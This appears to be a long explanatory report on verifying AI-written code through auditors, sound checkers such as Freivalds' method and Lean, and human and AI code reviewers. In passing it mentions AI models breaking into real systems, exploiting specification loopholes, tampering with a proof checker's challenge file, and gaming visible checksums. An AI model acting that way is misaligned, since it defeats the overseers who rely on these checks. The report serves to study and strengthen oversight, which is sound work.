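The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has earlier deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here refers to AI in general. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards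 for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't yet tested anything. Stan notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the planned controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which makes them relevant to the developer. But the developer will learn little from them until an auditor tests them and publishes the results.

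A supplier may also hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. It doesn't certify that a particular model is reliable, let alone that a particular code change is free of flaws. It may also cover only part of the supplier's business, so the developer should check that it includes the service they are buying. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the bodies that issue these certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that it addresses the impartiality of those bodies but not shared technology or the integrity of the evidence.

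### Whether to take the supplier's word

The best argument for trusting suppliers' own reports is that their staff know the most. Gomez and colleagues write that internal auditors can see how safety procedures work from day to day, while outside firms often lack detailed knowledge of a company's systems. Lam and colleagues add that auditors who run their own tests may not be able to judge those tests impartially. An auditor can assess the company's tests as an outsider. Suppliers also sometimes publish findings that embarrass them, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems.

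However, Anthropic found the fourth of those incidents only while preparing material for METR, so its account became more complete because an outsider was going to read it. Companies also decide what most outsiders see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Concerns inside a company may also never reach its public reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack.

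Financial auditors may use work done by a company's own staff, but the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, tells them not to rely on anyone with little objectivity, however competent. By that standard, a supplier's safety team could provide useful evidence if it reported to the board, but its evidence would be less useful if it reported to the executive in charge of the launch.

Hiring an auditor raises the question of whether the auditor can be trusted, a problem that Lam and colleagues call the "regress of mistrust". They propose reducing it by requiring auditors to disclose their criteria and results. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee the auditors, as the PCAOB does in finance. Both measures still require some trust, but they make it harder for an auditor to approve bad work unnoticed.

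The developer should generally trust a supplier's admissions more than its reassurances, since a supplier has little reason to invent a failure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates self-reported evaluations as providing very little confidence by themselves.

The developer can include its doubts about the supplier's report in the audit risk formula. Suppose control risk is 10% if the report is true and 100% if it is false. A developer who thinks the report is 80% likely to be true should use the average, 28%, which requires 172 reviews a month that find no errors, instead of the 69 needed if the report were certainly true. If an outside audit raised the developer's confidence to 95%, control risk would be 14.5% and 106 reviews would be enough. At $100 an hour, the 66 reviews saved each month are worth about $79,000 a year. Four such customers would together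 save enough to pay for a $300,000 audit, though an audit that cheap might not raise their confidence to 95%.

An average is reasonable for planning, but a false report stays false until someone discovers the problem. Until then, a developer doing 172 reviews would have about an 18% chance each month of accepting a batch in which 1% of the changes are flawed.

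## When is checking the output enough by itself?

For some kinds of work, the developer's doubts about the supplier don't matter. In Carlsmith's factoring example, multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right, regardless of what data the supplier trained on or whether the auditor was honest. Multiplication is a simple example of a sound checker, which never accepts an output that violates the specification, or does so only with a known, tiny probability.

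A sound checker makes detection risk so small that the audit risk formula gives an acceptable result even when inherent risk and control risk are both 100%. Evaluation awareness stops mattering too, because only correct answers pass a sound checker. But the overseer has to check every output, so checking must take much less work than redoing the task.

### Checking a product of matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs n of them (*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, 2025). In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer with far less work.

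Suppose a model is given two n × n matrices, A and B, and outputs C as their product. The checker draws n random digits, each 0 or 1, and arranges them in a column r. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. The two always match if C is right, and they differ with probability at least 1/2 if C is wrong. Each round requires three multiplications of a matrix by a column, which take about 3n² steps in total.

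For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but suppose the model's answer, C, has a 9 in place of the 8. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (4, 8) and Cr is (4, 9), so the checker rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), both are (4, 10) and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of r reveal the error.

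One round of the check misses a wrong C at most half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, d. In the row containing d, the difference between the two sides is a sum that includes d times one of the random digits. Whatever the other digits are, changing this one from 0 to 1 changes the sum by d, so for at least one of these two equally likely values, the sum is nonzero and the check detects the error.

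The rounds are independent, so k of them miss an error with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ. *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) gives this bound. For 20 rounds, the bound is one in 1,048,576. Even if a model returned 10,000 products a month and every one was wrong, the chance of accepting any of them would be less than 1%. With n = 10,000, recomputing one product takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take about 6 billion steps.

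The guarantee depends on the model having no access to the random digits until its answer is final. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) describes another method, which compares fixed checksums and accepts infinitely many wrong answers. A model with access to the checksums could try to produce one of those answers.

*Maverick* (2026), which deals with language models running on someone else's computers, draws r from a larger set of numbers called a finite field. The chance of missing an error is then at most one divided by the size of the field, so a single round can replace 20. But when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single column, checking the result takes as much work as computing it. A customer whose supplier passed such checks would also know only that the supplier had done the model's arithmetic correctly, not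 that the model had written good code.

### Answers that come with proofs

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) gives a general definition of a program checker. The checker receives an untrusted program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs of its choice. With high probability, it must accept if the program is right on all inputs and reject if the program's answer to the given input is wrong.

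One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers yes, the checker can use it to find the matching labels and then compare the networks directly. If the program answers no, the checker picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled copy matches the first network. If the two networks really differ, a correct program always gives the expected answer. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue to which one the checker picked, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the risk of accepting a wrong "no" to less than one in a million.

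A project summary on Grantome describes program checking as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. The project aimed to design checkers for problems that people solve with unproven rules of thumb. Program checking suits AI models well because they are an extreme case of an unproven method.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to supply the proofs themselves. They note that if a model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and answers 42 to a student's question, its average accuracy doesn't establish that 42 is right. A self-proving model gives its answer and then tries to prove to a verifier, a simple hand-written program, that the answer is correct. Soundness means that for every question and every wrong answer, no model can get the verifier to accept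 with probability greater than a small number s, even with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6, and s is zero here.

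| Training of the small model | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers is right most often, but its user can't tell which 2 answers in 1,000 are wrong. The model in the last row gets 14 in 1,000 wrong, and all 14 are among the 40 that the verifier rejects. The user needs some other way to answer those 40 questions but can rely on the other 960 answers.

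An overseer can also check a supplier's claim about a model's average performance with little work. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study an auditor who doesn't trust the supplier's results. Suppose the supplier grades the model's work on 10,000 tasks and understates the flaw rate by one percentage point. At least 100 of the grades must then be false, so an auditor who regrades 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one. To detect an understatement of size g, the auditor regrades a number of tasks proportional to 1/g. The number of fresh tasks someone must collect still grows as 1/g², and in general no protocol can avoid that. The result is still process evidence, as it is for any other evaluation.

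### Tasks that depend on judgement

All these checkers need a precise specification, but for a legal contract the specification is partly whatever a competent lawyer would approve. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether one untrusted model could prove that such work is good while a person makes only a few of the judgements. Earlier proposals had two models argue against each other, which assumes that one of them is truthful.

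Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such method works for every task. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the person has to check every one. Chen and colleagues show that such a method can work for robust tasks, where the result stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgements are wrong. The number of judgements the person must make can then be proportional to 1/ε, however many the whole task contains. If ε is 5%, that is some multiple of 20.

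Assuming robustness is reasonable for a question like whether a report is well written overall. The assumption fails for the flaws the developer fears most, because one missing permission check can expose every customer's invoices. Similarly, one clause can make a whole contract ruinous.

Replacing the person with another language model would save labour but lose the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a verifier model working near the limit of its competence may miss a flawed argument. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance.

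### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs are the most impressive AI work that people can now check soundly. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

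Lean's *Comparator* checks proofs from a source the overseer doesn't trust. The overseer writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof, and the model supplies a solution file. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the same statement with the same definitions, uses only the axioms the overseer permits, and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee assumes that the challenge file is trustworthy and that the kernel has no bug the solution could exploit. If the overseer adds a second, independently written kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

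The overseer must also avoid compiling the solution before running Comparator, because a malicious solution could alter the challenge file and so change the theorem. For the same reason, Comparator opens the solution in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer.

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working together found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

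The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Reading one a minute would take a full-time employee more than 20 years, and the reader might still not know whether the proof was right. Someone with the Lean files can check the proof without reading any of the messages. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository contains the files and instructions for checking them with Comparator.

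### Whether it is the right theorem

*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a Lean forum discussion from January 2026, shows how badly a formal statement can go wrong. Members examined a public attempt to state the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean. The file required a solution's duration, an ordinary number, to equal infinity. This is impossible, so Mirek Olšák could prove in a few lines that no such solution exists. The file also allowed an empty region of space, where every condition on the fluid holds automatically because there is no fluid. Olšák combined the two mistakes into a complete "solution" of the problem that involved no reasoning about fluids.

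OpenAI's theorems don't have this defect. They match two of the four statements that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts as settling the problem. Both of these statements allow an outside force. Whether a fluid can break down without one is a separate question that needs its own theorem, and a reader has to read the statement to notice the difference.

The gap between what was stated and what was intended mattered more for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists as a precise mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof, and in early November Douglas and colleagues were still checking that its definitions and statements matched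 the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

Later that month, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that the formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak. The proof was valid, but the theorem did not establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The paper concludes that for a problem like this, a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and the hard part is deciding whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

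Jason Rute, another member of the Lean forum, lists related questions in *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025), including whether an AI-written definition means what it appears to mean. In the Navier–Stokes discussion, he says he isn't worried about famous problems, because experts would quickly scrutinise any claimed solution. He worries more about minor theorems that get no such attention. The developer's 10,000 changes are much more like the minor theorems. If each change had its own formal specification that took an engineer ten minutes to read, reading them all would occupy about ten people full time.

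A proof checker also can't show whether earlier work was properly credited. The committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the work behind its Yang–Mills construction. In the Navier–Stokes case, Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the AI used. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were also working on closely related equations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

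Settling such a dispute requires evidence about the process, for example training data and records of what the agents read. The developer could face a similar problem if the model copied correct code from a project whose licence forbids commercial use.

### Code with a machine-checked proof

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A developer might use Lean to state that a program shows customers only their own invoices. An AI model would then write the program and a proof that it does this. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the statement holds for all customers and invoices, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tried.

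AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. In the same week that OpenAI started its agents, Anthropic finished formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which drew little attention. But these proofs can be extremely long. One reader of Computational Complexity reports that AI-assisted proofs about Turing machines, which are idealised computers, were around 1,000 times as long as the versions written for people. Length matters less when a machine writes and checks the proof, though it still adds computing time. A reader of *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalising OpenAI's proof used $1 million or $2 million of computing. At a ten-thousandth of the lower figure, a proof would cost $100, about as much as an hour of an engineer's review.

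These figures come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, so they are only a rough guide to invoicing software. A theorem has one fixed statement, while commercial code depends on databases, networks and other programs. Someone must describe their behaviour formally before anyone can prove much about the code.

That description can also contain mistakes. Another reader of the same article comments that formal verification checks whether people implemented what they wrote down, but can't tell them whether the specification itself was right. He expects cheaper proofs to help because people can revise a specification and try again more often. But if the model writes both the specification and the code, the developer must still rely on the model unless a person reads the specification.

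### What the specification leaves out

The statement about invoices is incomplete, because a program that never shows anyone an invoice satisfies it, much as the empty region of space satisfied the Navier–Stokes conditions. The developer could add that every customer must be able to see all of their own invoices. Then someone would have to decide what happens when a customer's accountant logs in, or when two companies merge. A model that has learned to look for loopholes may find the cases nobody thought of.

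Side effects are easy to overlook in a specification. A function could return the right invoices and also copy them to a public log. If the specification covers only the return value, a proof that the function meets it would still be valid despite the leak. The developer could forbid writing to files, but the function might still send the data over the network or slow the site down until it is unusable.

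Specifying each component correctly may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that failures in complex systems often arise from unexpected interactions between parts that all meet their requirements. The requirements themselves may also be faulty. Two code changes could each have a valid proof and still leak invoices when combined, if one relied on the other to check the customer's identity and the other didn't.

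Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting simpler, conventionally engineered guards around an AI system so that less depends on the AI. The developer could route every invoice request through one small program that checks ownership, which people would specify and prove correct once. If the model can't change or bypass that program, no code in the 10,000 changes can get another customer's invoice from the database. This seems much more practical than proving a separate theorem about each change. Guards work less well where they must interpret the world, as in a self-driving car, because recognising other vehicles usually takes AI, and a guard that relies on AI is no longer a sound checker.

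Most of the developer's work, such as making the invoice page easier to understand, has no complete formal specification. Suppose the model can supply adequate specifications and proofs for 2,000 of the month's changes, and people have confirmed that the specifications cover everything that matters. The limit of 100 flaws then applies to the other 8,000 changes, a rate of 1.25%. Without any process evidence, the developer needs 239 reviews that find no flaws, instead of 299. If proofs covered half the changes, 149 such reviews would be enough. The unproved changes still need reviewers who can recognise a flaw.

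## How well do people and AI reviewers catch flaws?

So far, the developer has calculated its sample sizes by assuming that reviewers notice every flaw in the changes they read. Suppose they notice only 60% of flaws. If 1% of the changes are flawed, each review has a 0.6% chance of finding a flaw, and the chance that 299 reviews find none is 0.994²⁹⁹, or about 16.5%, more than three times the 5% the developer planned for. Getting back to 5% would take 498 reviews, but the staff can manage only about 300.

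In general, if a share p of the changes are flawed and reviewers notice a share d of flaws, the chance that n reviews find nothing is

(1 − pd)ⁿ.

The number of reviews needed is roughly proportional to 1/d, so a plan for 69 reviews becomes a plan for 116 when d is 60%. The developer could also stay at 300 reviews and accept a detection risk of about 16%, but then control risk can't be more than about 30%. Flaw counts also need to be divided by d. If 300 reviews find 3 flaws, the reviewers probably missed 2 more, so the best estimate of the flaw rate is 1.7%, not 1%.

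To use the formula, the developer has to know d. It could slip 50 changes with known flaws into the reviewers' queue. If they caught 30, the estimate of d would be 60%. But at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 47%, in which case the developer would need 636 reviews.

### Flaws that a reviewer never recognises

If d is zero, the formula gives 1 for every n, so the batch passes whether the staff read 300 changes or all 10,000. An average detection rate can hide this problem. A rate of 60% might mean that reviewers have a 60% chance of noticing any flaw, or that they always notice some kinds and never notice others. In the second case, a batch whose only flaws are of the unnoticed kinds passes every time.

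*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments that each used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap year rule wrong, Claude found all five in every run. Other bugs broke a professional convention that nobody could infer from the code. For example, one function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. AI reviewers from different model families caught anywhere from 0% to 100% of these bugs, though five functions are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

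The developer's own business probably has such conventions. Suppose a parent company is allowed to see its subsidiaries' invoice totals but not the individual invoices, and this rule appears only in the sales team's contracts. An engineer who doesn't know the rule will approve code that breaks it, however carefully they read the code. Adding the rule to the specification would help more than another 300 reviews.

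### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests take the least effort of any output check, but they miss many flaws. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a model's fix works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into three of those projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

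The adjustment is large because the maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a serious flaw. Some rejections concerned only style, while others were for fixes that didn't work or broke other code. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. But the result does suggest that reviewers still have plenty to judge after code passes the developer's tests.

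### How many flaws AI reviewers catch

Since the staff can't read 10,000 changes, the developer might ask another model to do it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, tested three Claude models as reviewers. (Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review tool.) Each model reviewed the same 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were classified as wrong after stricter tests and a recheck by hand. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. The table shows their results at the lowest and highest effort settings tested.

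| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes caught | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | 35% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | high | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

At low effort, Opus sometimes barely looked. It accepted 18 changes without any reasoning beforehand, and 6 of those were wrong.

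Opus at high effort could review all 10,000 changes for only about $1,200 a month. If 300 of them were flawed, it would catch about 164 and miss 136, which is over the developer's limit of 100. It would also reject about 550 sound changes, so the staff would have more than 700 rejections to investigate but time for only 300.

The detection rates in the table may be too low. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem description may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable.

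Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report better results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off*. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, each built around a bug that people later confirmed. In half of the tasks, human reviewers had caught the bug before the project merged the change. In the other half, they had missed it. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, averaging 71.9%. A review cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%, so such figures go out of date quickly.

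Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they defined a catch. Shen and colleagues required the reviewer to reject the change, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a bug as caught if any of five comments described it. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change. At 10,000 changes a month, that would be more than 60,000 comments, and a person or another model would have to decide which to act on. Staff who read only the first comment on each change would learn of about 42% of the bugs.

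Detection also depends on the kind of flaw. After adjusting for other differences, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required knowledge of something outside those lines. At that ratio, a reviewer that catches 70% of the visible bugs would catch about 47% of the others. Bugs were also harder to detect in larger changes. On two large private codebases, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance fell by up to 25.5%.

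An invoice leak is often the harder kind of flaw to catch, because the changed lines may look fine and the missing permission check may belong in a different file. The developer should probably assume a lower detection rate for leaks than for bugs in general.

The AI reviewers spent most of their time reading and searching code and seldom ran it, and some were misled by the descriptions that came with the changes. Prompts that pushed them to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

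### People working with AI reviewers

People and AI reviewers notice somewhat different things. In CRBugBench, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at spotting severe bugs. Together they would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. That figure depends on the benchmark's design, which credits people with exactly half of the bugs, and the AI adds 64.2% of the other half. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody found.

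It also assumes that people review just as well after an AI has reviewed the work. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to whatever it flagged. In an older, more encouraging result, OpenAI reported in 2024 that people who used its code-criticising model assessed code better than unaided people in 60% of cases, according to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*.

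The best way to combine human and AI reviewers may be to let AI do checks that people would never get round to. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated AI reviews of published papers. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found errors there, which they thought a human reviewer wouldn't have done. But some of the scientists confirmed such a finding by asking another AI, and one admitted not reading all of the code.

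OpenAI has used an AI reviewer on every pull request inside the company since at least late 2025. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

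If checking a comment costs $20 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another $30 of damage by making engineers less attentive, then a comment about a bug that would cost $500 is worth making if it has at least a 9% chance of being right. For a $40 annoyance the chance must be at least 71%, and for a $50,000 invoice leak 0.1% is enough. The developer should therefore use different thresholds for different problems. OpenAI's reviewer makes this practical because it can take separate instructions for each project.

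The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Many of the comments were therefore useful, but these figures aren't detection rates, because they leave out flaws the reviewer didn't comment on. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

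### When the reviewer is the one who is wrong

As models improve, more of the apparent flaws in their work turn out to be the checker's own mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with reference answers supplied by experts. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of the 50 right.

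Tests can be wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular fix rather than every acceptable one. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels, they revised 11. Eight code changes labeled wrong were correct, and three labeled correct were wrong.

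They rechecked every label because rechecking only the disagreements between the model and the answer key introduces a bias. Corrections can then only raise the model's score, and cases where both are wrong in the same way are never found. This hardly matters for a physics calculation with a long numerical answer, since two independent mistakes would seldom give the same number, but it matters more when the only possible answers are "accept" and "reject".

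False alarms can also ruin the developer's sampling plan. Suppose reviewers flag 6% of changes that have no flaws. If 1% of the changes in a batch are flawed, reviewers checking 300 of them would raise about 18 false alarms and catch about 2 real flaws. A developer who accepts a batch only if there are no flags in the sample would then reject almost every batch. Someone therefore has to recheck each flag before it counts, and that person will sometimes dismiss a real flaw. If they dismiss one in ten of the real flaws that reviewers catch, the overall detection rate falls from 60% to 54%.

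### More code, fewer comments per line

Reviewers' detection rates were probably never constant, and they may be falling as the volume of code rises. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI to see how review has changed.

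About 17% of the pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 showed traces of AI authorship. The real share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled.

In June 2026, people other than the author still reviewed 79% of merged changes with no sign of AI, about the same as in early 2024, and 71% of those with one. But reviewers wrote far fewer comments per 1,000 lines of code. The average fell from 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI and 1.4 on the rest by June 2026. For accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually with automation, the share of changes that anyone reviewed fell from about half to 20%, although it fell much less in projects that were active throughout.

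Fewer comments per line could mean that the code has improved, but Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline only as a sign of reduced attention. The total number of comments may not have fallen, since comments per line roughly halved while the amount of code nearly tripled. Reviewers may be spreading the same effort over more code. In data from more than 10,000 developers that Shen and colleagues cite, teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time on each review, which doesn't suggest reduced effort.

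Having the developer's staff read faster wouldn't solve the problem. If they did 600 reviews in the time they now spend on 300 and their detection rate fell from 60% to 30%, the chance of missing a bad batch would still be about 16%.

### Testing whether the staff understand the work

An approval means little if the person who gave it didn't understand the change. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits for companies at the frontier of AI research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new component or an experiment, which may consist of hundreds of pull requests. The auditor studies it without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice. They have to explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find things on the screen but not to answer the auditor's questions.

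At least one person must have understood each important aspect of the work when the team approved it. If nobody understood an aspect, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until the team can show that someone now does. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Individuals aren't meant to suffer for a failed audit, since that would give them a reason to pretend they understood the work.

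One of the paper's invented examples shows why follow-up questions are necessary. A team has built a system that ranks trained models and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well and says the system leaves out runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where that happens, a colleague finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other scores. An unfinished run could have been promoted, and nobody knows whether one was. All the usual measures had looked fine, and a person had reviewed every pull request.

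The number of audits follows from the same arithmetic as the developer's sample.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Few audits are needed because the aim is to detect a widespread loss of understanding, not a 1% flaw rate. The numbers hold only if auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only 60% of the time, 22 audits would have a 74% chance of exposing a 10% failure rate, instead of 90%.

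Each audit takes a lot of work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months and about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. That is more than the 900 hours the developer's staff would spend on reviews over the same period. No company has run such a pilot yet, and if one found no problems, it would be hard to tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were easy to satisfy.

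A comprehension audit also doesn't look for flaws directly. In another invented example, a team passes despite a poor analysis because the engineer can explain what was done and what remains unknown. For the developer, such an audit would be a test of controls, with human review as the control. If engineers can't explain the invoice changes they approved last month, the developer has good reason to lower its estimate of d.

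AI reviewers already seem better than people at finding severe bugs, so one objection is that human understanding may not be worth the expense. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself. In practice, somebody also has to write the specification and decide what to do when a reviewer, human or AI, reports a problem, and people who don't understand the system will do both badly.

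### Helping weaker reviewers judge stronger models

Researchers have proposed ways to help reviewers judge work they couldn't assess alone. One is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. For example, one model might claim that a code change doesn't leak invoices, and the other that it does. The second model would have to point to the line that causes the leak, and the judge would need to examine only that line.

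Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. A reviewer might ask whether the code identifies the user, whether it looks up which invoices that user owns, and whether any route to the database avoids these steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, in which the combined answers to the easier questions become a training signal for the hard one. Even if every answer is correct, the reviewer can miss a leak through something nobody asked about.

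Debate seems to help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered before and after a debate, which separates the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily have been chance. When weaker AI models were the judges, results ranged from significant gains to losses. Even after the debate, the human judges were wrong more than four times in ten, so debate with human judges is still far from a reliable check.

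Formats other than debate may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average, but lowered the accuracy of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The gap in ability between judge and model also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best but success fell in every game as the supervised system got stronger. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier company using these methods in production.

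### Training a model to satisfy its reviewers

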